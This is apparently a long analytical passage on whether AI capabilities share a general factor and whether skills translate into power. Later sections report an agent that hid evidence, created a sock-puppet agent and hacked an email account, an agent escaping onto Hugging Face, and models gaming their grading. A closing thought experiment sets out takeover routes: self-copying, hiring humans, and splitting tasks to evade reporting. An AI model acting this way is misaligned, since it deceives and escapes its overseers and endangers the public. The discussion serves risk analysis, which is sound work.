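In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks and concluded that the models' capabilities "are not monolithic". They found three factors, which they called comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of ordinary text). Together these explained 82% of the variation. The statistical fit was poor, as they expected with so few models, and most of the models were from GPT-3's generation.

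Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample and found a general factor. They started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, removed near-copies, leaving 591, and compared scores on 12 tests. They also found a narrower factor for knowledge and reading. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the average correlation between the tests as 0.73 and the general factor's share of the variation as 65.6%, compared with the usual 40 to 50% in people.

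Burnell and colleagues' table also contains a strong common factor. Their tasks correlated at 0.56 on average, so by the shortcut a single component would capture at least 57% of the variation. Their method splits this shared variation among three correlated factors, whereas Ilić and Gignac's method assigns it to a separate factor. Thurstone and Spearman disagreed about human test scores in much the same way.

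### Results from 2026

Newer studies mostly find one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers ten standard AI tests, or benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) followed models released between 2019 and 2025. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) covers few models but uses 950 separate measures. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) covers only cybersecurity.

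| Study | Models | Tests or measures | Share of variation in the first factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* | 14 | 950 | 80% |
| *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* | 10 | 23 | 95% |

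The 95% figure is the least surprising, because the tasks behind it all come from one field. In the study with 950 measures, a shuffled table gave only 9%. The remaining fifth of the real variation was spread across many small components instead of forming a second ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones. A drop that small is hard to reconcile with the idea that models are bundles of unrelated skills.

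The share of variation that the first component captures also depends on whether each test is a whole benchmark or a single task. *BenchScope* (2026) analyzed the individual tasks in one coding benchmark and found that the first component captured only 16.5%. A benchmark score averages over many tasks, which cancels out a model's quirks on any one of them, so studies of whole benchmarks make models look simpler than they are task by task.

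Krakauer thinks the common factor is weakening. It accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 77% among those released in the next six months. He attributes the drop to companies beginning to specialise. Each figure is based on seven models, so the drop is at most a hint that the factor is weakening. His abstract gives a still lower figure, 64%, based on four models.

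He also reports that the abilities trade off against one another, because the correlations between what remains of the five test scores after he subtracts the common factor are mostly negative, averaging −0.24. But the subtraction produces this result by itself. Without the model's overall level, the five remainders must add up to about zero, so a model that is above its own average on one test must be below it on others. Five such remainders correlate at about −0.25 on average even if the abilities don't trade off.

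### Epoch's index

Epoch deliberately assumes a single factor in its Capabilities Index, which is the basis for the measure of progress at Anthropic. The index combines 41 benchmarks so that people can compare models that were never run on the same test. Suppose model A scores 40% and model B 80% on an old test, while B scores 20% and model C 60% on a new one. B's scores show that the new test is harder. A and C can be compared through B, and C ranks above A because C outscored B and B outscored A.

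*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the method, acknowledges that real capabilities probably depend on a range of skills. It mentions an analysis of almost the same data that found a second component, "Claudiness". Models that score high on this component are strong at coding but poor at vision and mathematics, a profile common among Anthropic's Claude models. Two models with the same index score can therefore be good at different things.

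The index has no natural unit either, so it can show that one model is ahead of another but not by how much. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a forum post, compares the index to IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 isn't the same amount of extra intelligence as a rise from 115 to 130. Chalmers had faced the same problem with his 10% gains.

How well the index predicts performance in real work is also disputed. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), examines estimates of the longest task a model can complete 80% of the time, based on its index score. Naam found that these estimates were 33 times longer than the figure OpenAI reported from its own research work and 41 times longer than Google's. The gap is large enough to matter, though some of it may come from which tasks researchers choose to hand over to the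 models.

### Why the scores rise together

A common factor across models may reflect how much computing power was used to train each one. In Burnell and colleagues' sample, the logarithm of a model's size correlated at 0.70 with comprehension, 0.51 with reasoning and 0.49 with language modelling. Ilić and Gignac found that models with more parameters (their adjustable numbers) scored higher on the general factor, with diminishing returns. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues argued in 2024 that families of models differ mainly in how efficiently they turn training compute into capabilities.

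These findings fit Thomson's model of a thousand independent skills, since a larger training run could improve most of them a little. AI developers can improve many skills at once, largely by training bigger models on more data. The studies of humans could not show whether developers had a way to do this.

Time has a similar effect, because later models are better at nearly everything. Krakauer removed the part of each score that a model's release date predicts, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. So progress over time doesn't explain most of the common factor. But models released in the same month can differ enormously in size, which this adjustment doesn't account for. Many models also learn from much the same text, and their developers try to do well on the same well-known tests.

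In Burnell and colleagues' data, models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at language modelling (−0.50). The second result may matter little to users, who rarely want a model to continue a random web page, but it shows that abilities that rise together as models get larger can move in opposite directions when developers change something else.

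*Safetywashing* (2024) asks whether AI safety benchmarks really measure progress on safety, and warns that scores on many of them rise with general capability. This correlation could mean that good behaviour is part of the common factor, which would support Mitchell's view that sensible goals come with intelligence. But it may show only that capable models know which answers the examiners want, since a model can pass an ethics test by knowing the right answers, as the philosopher who keeps making paperclips would.

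### Levels and profiles

A factor found across models provides very little information about any one model's strengths and weaknesses. If every model in the invented table scored 20 points lower on reading, they would all be much worse at reading, but the correlations and the 78% would stay the same, because they depend only on how models differ from one another. For the same reason, a test that every model fails has no effect on the analysis. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) makes the general point that an ability can't show up as a factor if no benchmark measures it or if models hardly vary in it.

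In 2025, METR compared AI models' abilities across domains. It measured tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and estimated the length at which models succeed half the time. For tasks done by looking at a screen and clicking, that length was 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and mathematics, but it was growing at a similar rate, so the abilities were rising together despite the gap.

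Comparing AI with people requires knowing the level of each ability. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) note that the most advanced models match experts on many hard tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. They propose publishing a profile of each model's strengths and weaknesses, which they argue would help with safety, governance and everyday use. Burnell, who had found the three factors, is a co-author.

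Dan Hendrycks and colleagues had turned a profile of this sort into a definition in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They call an AI an AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult, and score it on ten areas based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human abilities:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
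- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- seeing
- hearing
- speed

Each area is worth 10%, so a high score in mathematics can't make up for a lack of memory. GPT-4 scored 27%, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, scored a little under 60%. Both scored zero for storing long-term memories. A study of differences between the two models would not have revealed this weakness, because they shared it.

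The equal weights are still a choice, and they suit a comparison with people better than an assessment of danger. Drexler's expert, whom a drug has stopped from forming new memories, could score 90% and still be an expert. A system loses as many points for being unable to hear as for being unable to reason, although a system that can't reason is much less likely to design a weapon.

### Chollet's puzzles

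Chollet objected to most of these tests before the studies began. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that a test score measures skill, and that developers can raise a system's skill by giving it enough training data. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it started with, how much experience it had and how unfamiliar the tasks are. By that standard, a student who scores 80% after ten practice questions may be more intelligent than one who scores 90% after ten thousand. Ilić and Gignac similarly left open whether their general factor reflects intelligence or only achievement.

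Chollet's ARC tests are meant to make it hard for a system to score well just by training on more data. In the original version, a system sees a few examples of coloured grids changing according to an unstated rule, and has to apply the rule to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, uses interactive environments without instructions, so the system has to work out the goal by trying things. At launch, people could solve every environment, while the leading models scored under 1%.

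A common factor would not have predicted that result, because the same models did well on many other tests, and a person with such scores would have solved the puzzles easily. The result was a strong example for those who argued that models were collections of trained skills.

The example held for eight months, until OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November 2026 with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Even the lower score means a model can now work out most of these unfamiliar environments for itself. The 30-point difference suggests that some of the ability lies in the software around a model, much as Chollet argued in 2017 that human intelligence depends on tools and surroundings.

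Scores may have risen because models became better at learning new things, which would count as intelligence on Chollet's definition, or because developers trained them on so many similar puzzles that the new ones were no longer new to them. A high score on this test doesn't show which explanation is right, but scores on the next kind of puzzle might. If models start near zero again, most of the gain was in skill specific to ARC-AGI-3.

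### Research and judgement

The strongest current evidence that AI abilities are uneven comes from how well AI does AI research, the work that matters most for an intelligence explosion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

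Those two figures don't prove that the agents' abilities are uneven, because the second job may also be harder for people. The changes over time are easier to interpret. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that between March and October the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI cautioned that some of the rise could come from better delegation, because its researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents.

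Judgement seems to lag behind. METR reports its latest measurements in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the tasks. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. But in the same update, METR found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

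Hasan Baig, Hailey Joren and Joe Benton (2026) tested judgement directly in *TASTE*, which gives a model two proposals for AI safety research and asks it to pick the one that experts preferred. The best model agreed with the experts on 60% of 92 pairs, against an estimated 77% for humans. That is about 55 pairs, nine more than guessing would get on average, and luck alone often adds five. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance. That could be bad luck with so few pairs, but it is a poor result for a model that had just scored 100% on a version of ARC-AGI-3.

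*IdeaTaste* (2026), a much larger experiment, found a related weakness. Six models read the literature of four research areas up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with papers people published in 2026. The models chose much the same topics and methods as the human researchers, but rarely the same concrete plans. In a blind review, experts rated the proposals closest to the real papers in presentation and furthest below them in chance of success.

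The reviewers gave their lowest ratings to the proposals that resembled no human paper, which counts against the possibility that the models had good ideas people had missed. Still, experts can be wrong about which unusual ideas will work, and nobody has yet carried out enough of these proposals to check.

Judgement may lag because it is hard to check. As Toner pointed out, developers can more easily train systems on tasks whose results are easy to check, and finding out whether a research direction was wise may take years. If this is the explanation, judgement is a skill for which training signals are scarce, not necessarily a separate faculty that machines lack. It could improve quickly if someone found a good way to assess it sooner.

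### What this does to the objection

The claim that there is no single thing to improve has weakened the most. Hanson expected progress to need thousands of separate improvements, but larger training runs have raised scores across most of what researchers measure. The claim now applies only to speed, because training that depends on checkable answers improves some skills much sooner than others, and the slowest to improve can still delay research as a whole.

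Language models mostly fall into a single order, at least on standard tests, and the differences that order misses are fairly small. The claim that minds have no single ranking still holds when models are compared with people. A model that can work out unfamiliar environments on its own but can't tell a promising research proposal from a weak one is like the machine that scored 9 for programming and 2 for persuasion, and whether it ranks above a human still depends on how much weight each ability gets. This could change, since low scores have often risen.

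It is no clearer for machines than for people whether a single ability lies behind the common factor, because Thomson's arithmetic applies equally to both. Good's argument does not depend on the answer, as long as many abilities improve together.

These studies provide little evidence about the claim that no universal problem-solver exists, because the tests include only problems that people care about. The ARC results weaken the more modest claim that machines can only do what they were trained to do, unless the gains turn out to come from practice on similar puzzles.

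The complaint about shifting meanings has become more useful. A forecaster might see models' "intelligence" rising fast on Epoch's index and conclude that they will soon run a laboratory. The index measures benchmark performance, but running a laboratory also takes the judgement that models have so far lacked. The forecast may be right, but it needs evidence that models will gain this judgement as their benchmark scores rise.

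## 2025 to 2026: Whether superhuman skills add up to power over the world

By 2026, few people denied that AI beats humans at many demanding mental tasks. In his article discussing the disproof of the Jacobian conjecture, Noah Smith of Noahpinion added that AI had solved an important problem in quantum cryptography, and that the puzzles left by the mathematician Paul Erdős were almost "child's play" for the best models. Smith was struck by how little else had changed. Most people still did the same jobs, productivity growth was decent but not amazing, and slightly more people worked as long-distance lorry drivers than a decade earlier. So the dispute has moved from whether machines can have superhuman skills to what those skills would let them do.

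### Power instead of intelligence

In their widely discussed essay *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor split intelligence into "distinct underlying concepts, capability and power" (abstract, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger 2025). Like Kelly, they denied that one scale can measure intelligence across species, but their bigger objection to the risk argument was that what matters is power, which they defined as "the ability to modify one's environment". A chess program, for example, is highly capable at chess but has almost no power.

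They argued that people owe their power more to tools than to biology. Someone from the prehistoric savanna had much the same brain as a modern pollster but couldn't have forecast an election. They concluded that an AI should be compared with a trained team that has good tools, including AI tools, so progress in AI can improve the team as well as the AI.

In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor describe four stages between a technical advance and its effects on society. Developers build a more capable model, companies turn it into products, people learn to use them, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage limits how fast this can happen. Air traffic controllers, for example, still work with technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although its drawbacks are well known. Many of these limits lie outside the AI system, so it can't remove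 them by improving its own design. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself repeatedly. That concession matters more now that Anthropic says it has reached its threshold for automated AI research.

The four stages explain well why lorry drivers still have jobs, but they describe customers who can refuse. A hospital may take ten years to adopt an AI system, but a system that has broken into the hospital's computers doesn't need anyone to adopt it. Slow adoption is therefore much better evidence about economic growth than about attacks.

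Narayanan and Kapoor base their case for safety on a separate argument, that people can control AI systems even if the systems are misaligned. They recommend audits, monitoring and giving each program only the access it needs. They think this kind of control "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

### Room at the top

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that in many fields AI could not get far ahead of people because people are already close to the limit. For example, they expected that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

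The *AI 2027* team, including the blogger Scott Alexander, replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They saw no reason for the limit to lie at the human level, since people keep surpassing one another. The best forecaster in a village loses to the best in a city. In the 1980s the experts to beat were television pundits, but researchers have since found "superforecasters" who outperform them and better ways to combine many people's guesses. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they had never meant a fixed biological limit, and that better polling, for example, would improve everyone's forecasts.

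Even if they are right about forecasting, a small advantage can be worth a lot. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, where lower is better. Suppose a certain kind of candidate wins 70% of the time and nobody can tell in advance which ones will. A perfect forecaster says 70% every time and averages 0.21. A human team that says 60% averages 0.22, so a perfect AI would improve the score by only 0.01. But if a betting market also says 60%, a contract that pays a dollar if the candidate wins costs 60 cents and is worth 70 on average, so the AI would make an average profit of 17% on each bet. The opportunity would shrink as the AI bet more, but the AI would still have made money. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, gives money as an example of power because it helps with so many different goals.

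*AI 2027* addressed whether minds have a single ranking by repeating the parody about supersized machines. It also added its own comparison, that nobody can say whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew. The comparison is fair when the gap is large enough, though it assumes that AI will be that far ahead at nearly everything.

Their better point was about who adopts AI first. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at cautious institutions such as hospitals and courts, but the important users in the *AI 2027* scenario are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and use their own models as soon as they can. The two sides even disagreed about how fast doctors were adopting AI. Narayanan and Kapoor cited a survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, while their critics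 cited a study in which 76% used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

*AI 2027* accepted that control can work while AI is close to human level, but compared relying on it against much more capable AI to relying on a secure website for protection from a foreign intelligence service. Spy agencies have good computer security but still worry about whether their staff are loyal.

### What both sides signed

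In November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the people who wrote *AI 2027* published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" is developed, meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that if anyone built and deployed strong AGI within a decade, the result would not be normal at all.

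Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a company could create strong AGI in a laboratory, because they think it would have to learn from long contact with the real world. The other three expect strong AGI to follow quickly once AI automates AI research. At the time, their median estimates for its arrival were 2030, 2033 and 2035.

Some of their shared forecasts already look too cautious. They expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but it was settling famous open problems in mathematics the year after they made this forecast. They did better with their forecast that AI might match experts on nearly all existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028.

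Both sides also agreed that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and should not let current systems control data centres, nuclear weapons or government decisions. This advice doesn't depend on any scale of intelligence.

The statement is least helpful about uneven systems, which are the kind companies have actually built. Strong AGI has no important weaknesses by definition, so it is easy to agree that it would be extraordinary. A system that is far ahead of people at hacking and far behind them at laboratory work is not strong AGI, and the statement mostly treats it as normal technology. A footnote adds the *AI 2027* view that AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI.

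### Predicting and steering

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They divided the work of intelligence into predicting what will happen and steering, which is finding actions that lead to a chosen outcome. Good predictors tend to agree with one another because events prove them right or wrong, but good steerers may disagree because they may want different things.

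This follows Yudkowsky's 2008 definition and leaves the same gap, because skill in one field may not carry over to another. For example, a language model can be excellent at predicting the next word of a legal contract but bad at guiding a company through a lawsuit.

Steering also sounds much like Narayanan and Kapoor's "power", but an AI that is excellent at steering can't change anything without the means to act. Hanson raised nearly the same issue in 2008 when he asked how optimization power differs from wealth. Narayanan and Kapoor think that people can keep control of the means to act, while Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI good enough at steering will get hold of them.

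*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, makes an argument about speed that doesn't depend on ranking minds. It says a computer probably wouldn't need many more than a thousand transistor flips in a row to work out whether a neuron fires. At a billion flips a second, that would take a millionth of a second, while a neuron takes about a thousandth of a second to fire. A machine going through the same steps could therefore be about a thousand times faster, though it would still have to wait for experiments, as Kelly had pointed out.

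### Strange minds

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel made the fullest recent case against measuring intelligence on a single scale in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter did, but argue that for any formula that reduces it to one score, another, about equally plausible formula gives a very different result.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", meaning that AI's strengths and weaknesses come in combinations people aren't used to. For example, researchers can make an image-recognition program mislabel a photograph by changing it too slightly for people to notice. Critics took this as proof that such programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments in which the programs were responding consistently to real patterns that people can't see. They add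 that people fall for optical illusions, yet nobody concludes that humans lack general intelligence.

Their advice on testing also applies to enthusiasts, who can't infer broad ability from a high IQ score. On safety, they adopt the philosopher Susan Schneider's warning that AI may become superhuman without first becoming humanlike. A very capable system could then catch people off guard if they expected the humanlike stage to come first.

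So even a thorough rejection of a single scale of intelligence is no reason to worry less about AI. If anything, strange minds are harder to test, because examiners tend to look for the mistakes that people make. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think AI will probably keep some weaknesses compared with humans, so it is important to know whether those weaknesses would make it harder for AI to cause harm.

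### When more intelligence stops helping

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei had proposed asking, task by task, about the "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much additional intelligence helps. Economists ask the same question about how much output rises when a business adds one more worker or machine. An air force with plenty of pilots and no planes, for example, gains nothing from another pilot. Slow experiments, missing data, human laws and the laws of physics can limit the returns to intelligence. Amodei expected these limits to matter most at first, and intelligence to provide ways around many of them later.

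Chaos is one limit that intelligence can't remove. In some systems, such as the weather, a tiny error in measuring the present grows into a huge error in the forecast. If the error doubles every day, forecasting ten days further ahead requires measurements about a thousand times as precise.

In Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, Jerry Kaplan, who teaches a course on AI's social and economic impact at Stanford, dismissed the idea of an intelligence explosion because improvement runs into limits. He imagined improving a web browser until it fetched a page in a tenth of a second instead of ten seconds. It can never fetch the page before the user asks for it, so the improvement has to stop. He is right that there is a limit, but the browser in his example still becomes a hundred times faster before reaching it.

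Others locate intelligence in groups. James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas argued in 2026 that intelligence grows more through social organisation than through any one mind improving. The economist Glen Weyl goes further in Harvard's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), saying that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years as a collective of people and the natural world, and that AI becomes dangerous when it is separated from people. This is a good argument against picturing superintelligent AI as a lone genius, but it is less reassuring about a million AI agents that divide up their work, since they would also be a society and might not need people in it.

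### Warnings without a scale

Some current warnings don't depend on AI being more intelligent than people in any overall sense. Jan Kulveit and colleagues described one in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Economies and governments have served people partly because they couldn't run without human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI becomes cheap and good enough to replace people in one job after another, that reason for serving them weakens, even if no AI system ever rebels. A government that gets most of its revenue from data centres, for example, has less to fear from a general strike.

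*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that AI can escape adequate control without surpassing people in every field. It describes the problem as AI's consequential capabilities minus society's capacity to control them, but acknowledges that neither has an agreed measure. The subtraction is therefore only illustrative until someone specifies a particular ability and a particular safeguard.

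Christiano, who in 2018 had expected fast progress but no sudden jump, gave a much more urgent warning in Toronto in November 2026. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and put the odds at about even if development continues as fast as possible. By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and that a person could no more stop them than stop the US military. This definition is about who is in control, so it would apply to a system with uneven skills as much as to a brilliant one.

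His explanation of why AI might do this doesn't depend on a scale either. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes the worry that training rewards systems for high scores, which isn't the same as helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. Christiano's example came from a test by the UK AI Security Institute. To complete a task, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When people got in its way, it hid the evidence, created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user to support its request, and hacked the email of the person who maintained the code.

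Kaplan denies that computers have goals of their own, and cites the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face as evidence. He says that after the AI escaped, it didn't try to stay free but finished its task and reported the results. This is evidence against the idea that AI secretly wants freedom, but Christiano's argument doesn't assume that. A system that will deceive people and break into computers to finish an assigned task is dangerous if the task is big enough. Kaplan calls such behaviour a "bug", which is close to what others mean by misalignment.

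Christiano's dates do depend on broad ability. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gives about a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence will arrive within a year, and he describes systems "much better than humans at almost everything". Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who hosted the lectures, described the danger in the old terms, saying that nature has few examples of "a less intelligent system controlling more intelligent systems". A critic who rejects that comparison still has to answer the case of the agent and its sock puppets.

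### A hacker without hands

It is easier to judge whether skills add up to power by considering one particular system. Suppose a misaligned AI scores 9 out of 10 for both software and persuasion, 5 for judgement, and 1 for physical work, because it has no body and is bad at controlling robots. Suppose also that more control over the world would help it reach its goal.

An AI's software skills might let it copy itself to other computers and steal or earn money. With money, it can hire people to do physical work. This doesn't require superhuman persuasion, because a courier who takes a well-paid job moving boxes is acting in his own interest as far as he knows. It would therefore make little difference if Narayanan and Kapoor were right about persuasion. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), Christiano adds that an AI could recruit allies, set people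 with conflicting goals against one another, and leave the public unsure whether to blame the AI, the government or a technology company.

| What the system lacks | Could people or tools supply it? | What would still get in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Hands | Yes, for ordinary paid work | Helpers may notice something and report it |
| Craft knowledge | Only partly | A whole workforce may share it without being able to explain it |
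| Electricity and chips | Yes, while people keep the industries running | The system can't do without those people |
| Experimental results | Yes, from hired laboratories | Experiments take time |
| Judgement | Only partly | The system has to recognise good advice |

The people the system hires might report it. If it hires twenty people and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is only 36%. If it splits the work so that each person sees nothing odd, and each person's chance of reporting it falls to 1%, the chance that nobody does rises to 82%. Skill at persuasion and organisation therefore makes up for much of the system's inability to do physical work itself.

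Craft knowledge is harder to buy. Smith's example is the German company Zeiss, which makes mirrors for chipmaking machines. The mirrors are so smooth that if one were enlarged to the size of Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high. He says nobody can write down how Zeiss does it, because the knowledge consists of countless small tricks spread among its employees. He thinks AI could learn such tricks from cameras and sensors, but a factory's owners would have to install them. A plan that needs a new industrial process might therefore be more likely to fail than one that uses existing weapons or computer networks.

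An AI that can't run power stations or chip factories would be foolish to kill the people who do. For the time being, its weakness at physical work is a better protection against extinction than against takeover, because it could take control and keep people working. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, summarises Christiano's scenario in similar terms, with billions of copies of a rogue AI taking over the infrastructure that runs on the internet and then overthrowing the US government. The scenario, as he summarises it, doesn't require the AI to be good at physical work.

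Poor judgement is the weakness most likely to stop such a system, because it affects every choice, including whom to hire and when to act. Asking experts helps only if the system can tell which of them are right and can question them without giving itself away. Making more copies, as in Karnofsky's argument from numbers, doesn't help much if they all misjudge the same things. Current models seem to have poor judgement, at least about research, but nobody knows how long that will last. A system with poor judgement might also act too early, fail to take control and still do enormous damage.

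Narayanan and Kapoor's precautions would make each of these steps harder. A system without passwords, a bank account or an open internet connection has to get them before it can hire anyone. But companies want agents that can spend money, send emails and operate machinery, and each power a company grants is one the system no longer has to gain for itself.
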